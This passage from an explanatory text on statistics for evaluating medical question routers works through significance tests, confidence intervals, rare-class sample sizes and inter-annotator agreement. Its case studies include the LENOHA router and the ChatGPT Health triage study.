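P = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summing over k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

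Any result above 1 counts as 1. By convention, a difference is significant if P is below 0.05. For larger counts, a good shortcut is to check whether (b − c)² / (b + c) exceeds 3.84.

One example compares the answerable-question router with a program that labels every question "answerable". The counts worked out earlier from the router's accuracy and F1 imply that only the router was right on 66 unanswerable questions, and only the program was right on 22 answerable ones. The shortcut gives (66 − 22)² / (66 + 22) = 22, so the router is clearly better.

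Most papers publish totals without b and c, but the totals give the lead, b − c, which is occasionally enough to settle whether a difference is significant. A lead of five questions gives the smallest P when b is 5 and c is 0, and even then P is 2/32, or 0.0625. On the exact test, a lead of fewer than six questions therefore can't be significant at the 0.05 level, however large the test set. So neither the gain of three questions on the evidence step nor the five-question lead of Yu and colleagues' best ladder over their best flat router is significant.

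A larger lead may or may not be statistically significant, depending on how many questions each system alone got right. With the same features, Yu and colleagues' support vector machine classified 11 more questions correctly as a ladder than as a flat classifier. If the ladder alone got 11 questions right and the flat classifier alone got none, P is 0.001. If those counts were 40 and 29, P is about 0.2. Yu and colleagues did not publish the counts, so readers cannot tell whether the difference is significant.

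Arawjo prefers a slightly less strict version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and would treat a five-to-nil split as significant. For an interval around the difference between two routers, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary question to each of b and c. In the worst simulated cases, this method was more reliable than the Bayesian one that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for paired results.

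### The LENOHA router

A Japanese study, *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (Sato, Matsushita and colleagues, 2025), shows how these tools work on a real router and where they stop being useful. It describes LENOHA, a system for patients awaiting a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera. The router compares each message with a bank of questions prepared under specialist supervision, about 4,000 for extractions and 1,600 for gastroscopy. If the message is similar enough to one of them, the system treats it as clinical and returns that question's approved answer word for word. Otherwise it treats the message as small talk, and a small language model running on the clinic's own computer writes a reply. No language model composes a medical answer as long as the router recognises the medical questions.

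The test set had 400 messages, 200 for each procedure, half of them clinical and half small talk. Two language models, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4, drafted all the messages, and specialists reviewed them. Two specialists independently reviewed the clinical messages and agreed on every label. The small-talk messages were checked for natural Japanese and the absence of clinical intent, but no second expert reviewed them.

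The drafting instructions made the task easier than it would be in a real clinic. All messages had to be in grammatical standard Japanese, with no dialect or dropped particles. The small talk had to avoid anxiety, cost, scheduling and other topics on the clinical list. A patient's message such as "so nervous I can't sleep lol" would be harder to classify than any message the instructions allowed.

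The best of the four router versions used a language encoder called E5-large-instruct. It made seven errors, for an accuracy of 98.3% and a Wilson interval of 96.4% to 99.1%. The normal approximation would have given 97.0% to 99.5%. The choice of formula begins to matter at this level of accuracy, since the highest plausible error rate is 3.6% by the Wilson method and 3.0% by the normal approximation.

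The router misclassified four small-talk messages as clinical questions and three clinical questions as small talk, including "What should I do if I feel numbness in my tongue or lips?" The system would have passed that question to the conversational language model, which is what its designers wanted to prevent. Three misses among 200 clinical questions give a miss rate of 1.5%, with a Wilson interval from 0.5% to 4.3%.

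The interval covers only the chance variation from sampling these messages rather than other similar ones. The study's own results suggest that this may be a small part of the uncertainty. Sato and colleagues had set each router's cut-off on separate validation sets of 400 messages per procedure, drafted by a different group of language models. On gastroscopy, a router using the older encoder SBERT scored 92.8% on the validation set (interval 89.8% to 94.9%) but 83.5% on the test set (77.7% to 88.0%), and the two intervals don't overlap. On tooth extraction, a router using the encoder MiniLM rose from 78.8% to 91.5%. The change of drafting models is a likely cause, and real patients differ from both groups of models. E5-large-instruct's scores stayed within about a point on both procedures, which is encouraging, but Sato and colleagues list the lack of real patient messages among their limitations.

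### "Not significantly different" and "equivalent"

Sato and colleagues gave the same 400 messages to two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, in April and May 2025. Newer models have since replaced both. GPT-4o misclassified six messages, all of them small talk that it labelled clinical, such as "The receptionist was very kind." GPT-4o and the local router never misclassified the same message, so they differed on 13. The local router was right on six of these and GPT-4o on seven, the most even split possible, so the P value for the difference is 1.

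The abstract correctly calls the two routers "statistically indistinguishable", but one could still be better than the other. The Bonett–Price interval for the difference runs from 1.6 points in favour of the local router to 2.1 points in favour of GPT-4o. Both routers have error rates below 2%, so the data are compatible with one making more than twice as many errors as the other. With 13 disagreements, the difference would have been significant on the exact test only if they had split at least 11 to 2.

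Miller's fifth recommendation would have shown this in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, a paired test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

questions, where v is the variance of the difference in score on one question. For right-or-wrong answers v is close to the share of questions on which the two disagree, here 13/400. With 400 messages, the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect is about 2.5 points. Detecting a difference of one point would take about 2,550 messages. Sato and colleagues do mention the limited power, though elsewhere in the paper they describe the performance as comparable.

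To show equivalence, a developer has to decide beforehand how large a difference would be harmless, then show that the whole interval fits inside that margin. The LENOHA result fails with a margin of one point. It would pass with a margin of three points, but then one router could make three times as many errors as the other and still count as equivalent.

The totals also don't show which kinds of questions each system missed. GPT-4o missed no clinical questions and the local router missed three. This difference is not significant either (P = 0.25), but a clinic choosing between the two should care more about those three questions than about the tie in total scores.

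### Another model's perfect score

Gemini made no errors. The normal approximation would put its accuracy at 100% with no uncertainty, but the Wilson interval is 99.0% to 100%, so Gemini might still misroute up to one message in a hundred of this kind. How it would do on messages from real patients is unknown. A perfect score also means that this test can't measure further improvement or separate two models that both get everything right, even if one would do much better on harder messages.

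Gemini reproduced all 400 labels, so they follow a pattern that a capable system can recognise, and random labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the local router's seven errors. A few labels are still debatable. For example, the router was marked wrong for treating "Are you available at the end of this month?" as clinical, but a patient sending that to a clinic could easily be asking for an appointment.

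Whether Gemini was significantly better than the local router depends on how many comparisons are counted. Gemini did better on seven questions and the router on none, which gives P = 0.016. But when no real differences exist, about one test in 20 will still show a "significant" difference by chance, so running many tests is likely to produce some. The Holm method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest P value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.

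Sato and colleagues say they planned five comparisons, each between the local router (E5-large-instruct) and one other system. The P value for Gemini is the fourth smallest of the five, so the Holm correction doubles it to 0.03, which makes Gemini significantly better than the local router. Their table instead gives 0.06, which is not significant. That figure matches a correction over all 15 possible pairs of the six systems, which multiplies the P value by four.

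Differences that readers take for granted may also not be significant after correction. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public ranking of language models and found this for a third of the gaps between neighbouring models.

### Reporting the best of 84 runs

Picking the highest of many scores creates a similar problem, even without a significance test. Yu and colleagues tried 42 pairings of classifier and clues on the five-way task, each as a ladder and as a flat router, which gave them 84 scores. The highest was 59.5%. A high score can come from a good router, lucky questions or both. Picking the highest favours routers that had lucky questions, so the top scorer would probably do worse on new ones.

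The 84 scores average 49.8%. If every router had exactly that true accuracy and each were tested on its own 200 questions, each score would have a standard error of 3.5 points. The best of the 84 scores would be, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the true accuracy, at around 58%. So a score close to the published best could appear even if no router were better than any other.

In reality the luck was partly shared, because all 84 runs used the same questions and many used nearly the same clues. If the runs had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's bonus would shrink from almost nine points to about six. There is also good evidence that the winning design, the support vector ladder, was better than average, since its scores with the six sets of clues ranged from 54.0% to 59.5% and never fell below the overall average. The mean of those six scores, 56.8%, is a more sensible estimate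 of its accuracy on new questions. Even that may be a little high, because the design was singled out from 14 using the same data.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't fix this. The Wilson interval for 119 out of 200 is 52.6% to 66.1%, but its 95% guarantee applies to a router chosen before anyone saw the scores. The simple fix is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it once on another. Sato and colleagues did this for their cut-offs, but they chose the best of their four encoders on the test set. This hardly matters here, because the winner beat the runner-up, the plain E5 encoder, by 15 messages to one.

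### Why cross-validation folds are not separate experiments

Yu and colleagues scored all these runs by four-fold cross-validation, in which the training sets overlap. Each router trained on 150 questions, and any two of the four shared 100 of them. Every question was used for training in three of the rounds, so a single badly labelled one could cause mistakes in three of the four test groups.

The standard error formula assumes independent results from one fixed router. The Iowa results came from four related routers, so the intervals given for them above are approximations. Calculating a standard error from the spread of the four group scores would be no more reliable, because the groups are not independent experiments and four scores give only a rough estimate of spread.

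Repeating the cross-validation doesn't add evidence either. Ten rounds with different random splits would produce 2,000 results, and putting n = 2,000 into the formula would make the interval about a third as wide, but the results would still come from the same 200 questions. Yu and colleagues also split the questions into ten groups instead of four and got comparable accuracies. This shows that the number of groups made little difference, but not whether these 200 questions were unusually easy or hard.

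## Classes with only a handful of questions

If a router had recognised all eight non-clinical questions in the Iowa set, its measured recall for that class would have been 100%, but its true recall could have been much lower. A router with true recall R has a probability of R⁸ of recognising all eight, which is still 2.5% when R is 0.63. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval therefore runs from 63% to 100%, so even a perfect result would not rule out a router that lets through more than a third of non-clinical questions.

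The other 192 questions don't narrow the interval for non-clinical recall. Recall is a share of the questions in one class, so the n in the interval formula is that class's own count. If Yu and colleagues had labelled another 1,800 clinical questions, the interval for overall accuracy would have shrunk to about a third of its width, but the interval for non-clinical recall would still have started at 63%.

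The same thing happens in the invented example of 200 patient messages. The router's accuracy of 89.5% has a Wilson interval of 84% to 93%. Its recall on urgent messages is 60% (12 of 20), with a wider interval of 39% to 78%. Precision has a different n again, the 18 messages that the router classified as urgent.

Small classes also make it hard to compare two routers. A difference is significant under McNemar's exact test only if one router leads by at least six questions. With only eight non-clinical questions, one router would have to correctly identify at least six that the other missed.

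### No misses and the rule of three

A developer who sees no misses in a class may be tempted to report a miss rate of zero. A simple rule gives a more honest figure. If the true miss rate is q, a router gets n questions right in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so after n questions with no misses, the upper 95% limit for the miss rate, q, is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. GPT-4o missed none of the 200 clinical messages in the LENOHA test, so its miss rate on messages of that kind could be as high as 1.5%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 clinical messages without a miss.

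The approximation is poor for very small classes. With eight questions it gives 37.5%, while solving the equation exactly gives 31%. (The interval that started at 63% allows a miss rate of 37% because it leaves 2.5% at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.)

### How many questions a rare class needs

To estimate a recall near R to within d either way, the class needs about

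n = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / d²

questions. For a recall of 90% and a margin of five points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 questions. If the class makes up 4% of all questions, as the non-clinical ones do in the Iowa set, a random sample has to contain about 3,500 questions to yield 139 of them. Half of such samples would fall short, and a developer who wants a 95% chance of getting 139 should plan for about 4,000.

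The next table shows what smaller samples buy when the router gets 90% of the class right.

| Questions in the class | Correct | 95% Wilson interval for recall | Random sample needed if the class is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% | 250 |
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 500 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 1,250 |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 2,500 |
| 140 | 126 | 84% to 94% | 3,500 |

A few hundred labelled questions can give a reasonably narrow interval for overall accuracy, but they provide little information about accuracy on a class of this size. An emergency class may make up much less than 4% of the questions.

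### Why most alarms can be false

Precision depends on how common a class is as well as on how good the router is. Take a router for emergencies with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 95%, where specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly leaves alone. With prevalence π, recall R and specificity S, its precision is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)(1 − S))

The table applies this to 100,000 messages.

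| Prevalence | Emergencies | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The router is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 1%, about one in six of its alarms is a real emergency. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to raise the specificity from 95% to about 99%.

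Once a router is in use, its precision is fairly easy to measure, because someone can review the alarms. Recall is harder to measure. In the 1% row, the router misses 50 emergencies among 94,100 messages that raised no alarm, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 1,900 of those messages, on average, to find one miss.

### What a balanced test set can measure

Developers often avoid labelling a large random sample by choosing equal numbers of messages from each class, as Sato and colleagues did for LENOHA. A test of 278 messages, with 139 emergencies and 139 others, estimates both recall and specificity precisely enough for a first look. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample would need 13,900 messages to contain that many emergencies.

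Such a test cannot show how common emergencies are, because the developer chose the mix of questions. Its raw accuracy and precision also depend on that mix. To predict them for real use, the developer has to estimate the prevalence from another source, such as a labelled random sample of a clinic's messages, and put it into the formula with the measured recall and specificity.

The prediction can still be very uncertain. Suppose a router raises one false alarm on 100 non-emergency messages, for a specificity of 99%. The Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.2% to 5.4%. At 1% prevalence, and with recall fixed at 95%, the share of alarms that are real could be anywhere from 15% to 84%, which is too wide a range for a clinic to plan its staffing. To estimate precision in use, having many ordinary messages matters as much as having enough emergencies.

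The formula also assumes that the emergencies in the test resemble those patients will send. This is doubtful because the way they are collected affects which kinds are included. A developer who searches old messages for "chest pain" will find emergencies that a keyword rule could catch. One who collects messages that nurses escalated will leave out those the nurses missed. Doctors who write the messages themselves may describe textbook cases. In each case the measured recall is likely to be too high, and adding more questions from the same source won't correct it.

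### Many classes and little data

Question routers with many categories nearly always have some tiny ones. Two older data sets show how small they can get.

The first question set comes from a 2012 doctoral thesis by Li and consists of questions from doctors in an Australian intensive care unit. In *Toward a Natural Language Interface for EHR Questions*, Roberts and Demner-Fushman describe two groups that a patient's electronic health record (EHR) could answer: 432 questions for the written notes and 17 for the structured database. A router that always chose the notes would be 96% accurate on these questions. One that got all 17 database questions right could still have a true recall of only 80% on database questions in general. Li's classifiers reached about 90% accuracy on the types and templates of answerable questions, but did badly on the categories of unanswerable ones, which varied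 widely in size.

Roberts and Demner-Fushman also sorted the 449 questions by type of answer. About 215 are yes-or-no questions, while four are about a trend and three have a person or organisation as the answer. They then drew a sample of 100 that oversampled the rare categories. Oversampling could add few questions from such small categories, and the sample contained only two about trends and two about people or organisations.

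The second data set is larger. In *Automatically Classifying Question Types for Consumer Health Questions*, Roberts, Kilicoglu and colleagues (2014) used 1,467 requests that members of the public had sent to a US information centre on rare diseases. Many requests contained several questions, so the team split the requests into 2,937 single questions and sorted these into 13 classes. They trained a support vector machine, whose best accuracy in five-fold cross-validation was 82.4%.

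They also published the recall for each class, which most developers at the time did not. The recalls convert into whole numbers of questions. (The class counts add up to 2,878, and the paper does not account for the other 59.)

| What the question asks about | Questions | Found | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment or prevention | 673 | 604 | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| General information | 520 | 487 | 94% | 91% to 95% |
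| Inheritance or spread | 420 | 361 | 86% | 82% to 89% |
| Prognosis | 313 | 250 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| Other effects of a disease | 275 | 183 | 67% | 61% to 72% |
| Diagnosis | 229 | 172 | 75% | 69% to 80% |
| Doctors or organisations | 128 | 101 | 79% | 71% to 85% |
| Cause | 119 | 93 | 78% | 70% to 85% |
| Signs and symptoms | 103 | 89 | 86% | 78% to 92% |
| Other | 38 | 12 | 32% | 19% to 47% |
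| Complications | 32 | 17 | 53% | 36% to 69% |
| Outside the system's scope | 16 | 1 | 6% | 1% to 28% |
| Part of the body | 12 | 2 | 17% | 5% to 45% |

The four smallest classes hold 98 questions, and the router classified 32 of them correctly. If it had missed all 98, its accuracy would have dropped by only 1.1 points, to 81.3%. The unweighted average recall across the 13 classes is 65%, which better shows how uneven the router's performance was.

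The class of 16 serves the same purpose as the non-clinical class in the Iowa set, which is to catch questions that the system cannot handle, such as one about which genes lie on a particular chromosome. The router put five questions in this class, one of them correctly, and sent the other 15 out-of-scope questions to be answered as if they were about a disease. A small class can show that a router is bad at something more easily than that it is good, and here even the upper end of the interval, 28%, would be a poor result for a safeguard.

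A shortage of training examples was part of the problem. Many of the key words that indicate a question's type were rare. "Dermatologist" and "remedy" each appeared only once as a key word. When Roberts and colleagues kept only questions whose key words occurred at least ten times, accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. Class size was not the only factor, because the router did far better on the 103 questions about symptoms than on the 275 about other effects. The recalls in the table are a best case because people marked the key words by hand. When software identified them instead, overall accuracy fell to 80.4%.

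A modern language model can sort questions without training examples from every class, which removes this cause of low recall. A developer still needs test questions from each class to find out how well the model sorts them.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that gives health guidance to the public, including how urgently to see a doctor. Two days later Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York, began testing it. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the reference label.

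The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios. Each came in one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, which made 60 vignettes (short case descriptions). They then produced 16 variants of every vignette by changing four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. ChatGPT Health answered each of the 960 prompts in a new conversation by choosing one of four letters:

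- A, monitor at home
- B, see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D, go to the emergency department now

The finding that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies drew attention. Healthcare Brew (2026) correctly reported it as a share of the cases that needed emergency care. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, an article for British GPs, gives the correct share in its title but wrongly describes it in the text as more than half of all cases in the test. Of the 480 responses to vignettes with a single correct triage level, 43 (9%) under-triaged the patient and 119 over-triaged, mostly patients who could have stayed at home.

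The 52% is 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes, which describe two conditions. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* published, one reviewer worked out from a chart that only four vignettes were labelled "emergency department now". The reviewer was concerned about so small a sample because under-triage of emergencies was the paper's main claim.

In reply, the authors broke the figure down and also tested four textbook emergencies. The table shows how many responses fell short of D.

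| Condition | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned worrying signs but described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The other five errors concern diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In all 33 cases the tool chose C, which advises seeing a doctor within two days. Pulse's statement that the tool suggested staying at home or booking a routine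 appointment does not match its answers in these emergencies.

All 128 of the tool's responses to the textbook cases were correct. Pooling them with the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health would fail in a real emergency, because the conditions were not a random sample of the emergencies patients have. The authors chose the last four because they were classic presentations. They ran these tests on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main ones, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

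The test included more emergencies among 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis and bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, for which the reference label was "C or D". ChatGPT Health chose C or D in 382 of 384 responses, but because either letter counted as correct, these cases could not add to the evidence on missed emergencies.

Three physicians independently set the reference labels using published guidelines, and reached a kappa of 0.90. All three co-wrote the study, and one had compiled the guidelines for the others. The kappa covers every level of urgency, so it does not show how well they agreed on the four emergency vignettes.

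### Sixteen versions of the same patient

In the second round, the same reviewer also objected that the variants had hardly any effect on most answers, so the team had not really tested the tool 960 times. The authors agreed that the 960 responses were not 960 independent clinical scenarios.

Statisticians call the variance factor for grouped results, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size:

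effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of responses in each group, and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same group. If responses to the 16 variants of a vignette were no more alike than responses to different vignettes, ρ would be 0 and the 64 emergency responses would count as 64 independent responses. If all 16 variants always got the same answer, ρ would be 1 and the 64 responses would count as four.

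The published counts are enough for an estimate. The four vignettes had 13, 15, 5 and 0 errors out of 16. A standard method compares the variation between vignettes (a mean square of 3.06) with the variation within them (0.114):

ρ = (3.06 − 0.114) / (3.06 + 15 × 0.114) = 0.62

The design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.62, or about 10.3, so the effective sample size is 64 / 10.3, or about six. The Wilson interval for the under-triage rate is 40% to 63% if the responses are treated as independent, but 20% to 82% with an effective sample of six.

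Even this estimate is too optimistic, because the two asthma vignettes describe the same patient, as do the two about ketoacidosis. Grouping the vignettes by condition gives an effective sample of about three and an interval of 13% to 88%. Four vignettes are also far too few to estimate ρ well, so all these numbers are rough. If the team had used its 64 prompts on 64 different emergencies, the effective sample would have been 64.

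The perfect score on textbook emergencies needs the same caution. Applying the rule of three to the 128 responses gives an upper limit of 2.3% for the miss rate. But those responses cover only four conditions, and if each condition counts as one success, the exact upper limit for the share of such conditions the tool would miss is 53%.

Grouping can also create a spurious finding. ChatGPT Health rated its confidence in every answer, and its average rating was about three points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. This difference was highly significant when all responses were treated as independent (P < 0.001), but comparing responses to the same vignette showed no significant link between confidence and correctness (P = 0.47). The tool was somewhat more confident on easier vignettes, but its confidence did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones on the same case. Confidence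 ratings were no more useful in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), where the chatbots reported high confidence for all 23 psychiatric emergencies they under-triaged.

The 95% interval for the physicians' kappa may have a similar problem. The published interval is 0.88 to 0.92, but a rough calculation for 60 vignettes and a kappa of 0.90 gives about 0.83 to 0.97. The published interval is about as narrow as 960 separately labelled cases would give, which suggests that someone counted every variant as a separate case.

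The claims about suicide warnings rest on few scenarios too. The team wrote seven in which a patient mentions suicidal thoughts, and recorded whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a crisis line. The banner appeared in some or all variants of four of the 14 vignettes and in none of the others. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release for the study, quotes the study's senior author as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". But the banner appeared at least sometimes in one of the three scenarios with an identified method, one of the three with active thoughts but no method, and the only one with passive thoughts. These are too few scenarios to rank the three groups. The evidence that the banner was unreliable is much stronger. In one scenario it appeared in all 16 variants, and after the team added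 normal laboratory results it appeared in none.

The 16 variants do serve their intended purpose, which was to measure the effect of changing one detail while the medical facts stay the same. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the recommendation moved away from its baseline in 8 of 240 responses without a reassuring friend or relative, and in 32 of 240 with one. About half of the shifts were towards less urgent care. Each vignette is compared with itself, so differences between vignettes cannot explain the increase.

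### Replies from the authors and OpenAI

The authors accepted that a small emergency sample limits the precision of the rate, but argued that the failures were clear and could harm patients. This is a fair defence of a narrower claim, because missing the same asthma attack in 28 of 32 attempts is good evidence that the tool had a problem with that patient but weak evidence about emergencies in general. After the second round, the authors added that nobody had tested whether the failure extends to other acute conditions. They also changed the title, which had referred to under-triage in consumer AI as a whole.

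Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the 52% figure, however, and argued that real performance was unlikely to be better, because patients give less complete information than the vignettes do. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse that the company welcomed independent research, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the model is continually updated. OpenAI also says that the product is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that people use it for triage despite the disclaimer.

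OpenAI's objection to the format is reasonable. The prompts required the tool to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which now have successors. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. The rate was 50% when the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter.

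In the free answers, the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared, which the scoring rules counted as a C. The answer format can therefore change the rate substantially. But these percentages come from the same four vignettes, so they have the same weakness as the 52%. The team also did not test ChatGPT Health, so its results cannot show what the product would have done with a different prompt. In the original study's data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four vignettes in their basic form, and the Wilson interval for one out of four is 5% to 70%.

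With so few vignettes, a single disputed label can change the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician with emergency experience to review a sample of the models' answers, and the physician did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. If C were the correct label for asthma, 28 of the 33 errors would no longer count as errors. The emergency class would contain only one condition, and the under-triage rate would be 5 out of 32, or 16%.

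## Measuring how far experts agree on labels

One physician's doubt about the asthma label undercut the main result of the ChatGPT Health test. To find out how common such doubts are, researchers ask two or more experts to label the same questions without conferring, then compare the labels to measure inter-annotator agreement. This shows whether the experts apply the categories in the same way, but it doesn't prove that a label is right, because experts can share a mistake.

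### Two doctors and 200 questions

Suppose two doctors sort 200 questions into clinical and non-clinical. Each calls eight questions non-clinical, but they have only four of these in common.

| | Second doctor: non-clinical | Second doctor: clinical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: non-clinical | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| First doctor: clinical | 4 | 188 | 192 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

Percentage agreement, Pₒ, is the share of questions with matching labels. Here it is (4 + 188) / 200, or 96%.

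That sounds excellent, but two doctors who each picked eight questions blindly would do nearly as well. The chance that both call a given question non-clinical would be 0.04 × 0.04, and the chance that both call it clinical would be 0.96 × 0.96. Their expected agreement is therefore

Pₑ = 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.923

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the experts have closed:

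κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.48

If the first expert puts a share p₁ of the questions in a class and the second puts a share p₂ there, Pₑ is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative if the experts agree less often than they would by chance.

Three other coefficients are in common use. For two experts and two classes, they all use the average share p = (p₁ + p₂) / 2, which is 0.04 here.

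Fleiss's kappa works for any number of experts. For each question it takes the share of pairs of experts who chose the same class, so if five of six experts call a question clinical, 10 of the 15 pairs match. With two experts, chance agreement is

Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)²

and the rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

When two experts each label all n questions, the observed disagreement Dₒ is 1 − Pₒ, and the expected disagreement Dₑ is 2p(1 − p) × 2n / (2n − 1). The factor 2n / (2n − 1) corrects for small samples. Alpha can also handle missing labels, which helps when each doctor has time for only part of the set.

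Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

Pₑ = 2p(1 − p)

For the two doctors this is 0.077, so AC1 is (0.960 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or 0.96.

The choice of coefficient hardly matters when the classes are about equally common. In an example from *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, an AgreeStat chapter by Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, two raters sort 100 people into two groups. They agree on 35 people in the first group and 40 in the second.

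| Coefficient | Two doctors, rare class | Gwet's example, balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 96% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The doctors agree far more often than Gwet's raters, but their kappa is slightly lower. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and have argued for decades about whether it is a fault in kappa.

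### The dispute over kappa

Gwet thinks it is a fault, because Cohen's Pₑ is a probability of agreement only if the two experts label independently, and competent experts rarely do. Two doctors who read "What is the drug of choice for epididymitis?" both call it clinical because it plainly is, so it makes little sense to treat agreement on 92% of the questions as luck. AC1 assumes instead that experts are sure about most questions and toss a coin for the rest. Gwet estimates the share decided by coin toss as 4p(1 − p), which is 15% for the two doctors. Half of those labels would match by luck, which gives the 0.077 above.

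Several medical statisticians agree with Gwet. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 or a similar measure when one class contains more than about 60% of the cases. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorder. Pairs of raters agreed on schizoid personality disorder in 88% to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa for any pair was 0.565, while AC1 for the same pair was 0.757. The paper favours AC1 because it is closer to the percentage agreement.

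Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 corrects for chance agreement using 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. This term shrinks as a class becomes rarer, so for a fixed percentage agreement AC1 rises even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In their example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and disagree as often as those totals allow, which leaves them agreeing on 80% of cases. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

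The same test can be applied to the two doctors by keeping their totals at eight non-clinical questions each and changing only the overlap.

| Questions both call non-clinical | Percentage agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the doctors had not labelled any of the same questions non-clinical, their AC1 would still be 0.91. Anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that the labels were sound, although the doctors had never agreed that a question was non-clinical. Kappa is the better measure for a router that has to catch such questions, because it would reveal this disagreement.

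The table also shows a weakness of kappa, which changes by 0.13 with a single question more or less in the overlap. In extreme cases kappa becomes useless. In *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with medical expertise checked whether 30 questions met the criteria for the data set, and all three agreed on 29. If 89 of their 90 labels were "yes" and one was "no", Fleiss's kappa would be −0.01. With a second "no" on the same question, it would be 0.49. Parekh and colleagues reported an AC1 of 0.96 instead, arguing that kappa and alpha are unreliable when labels are this lopsided. But if hardly any questions failed the criteria, even a high AC1 can't show whether the annotators would recognise one that did.

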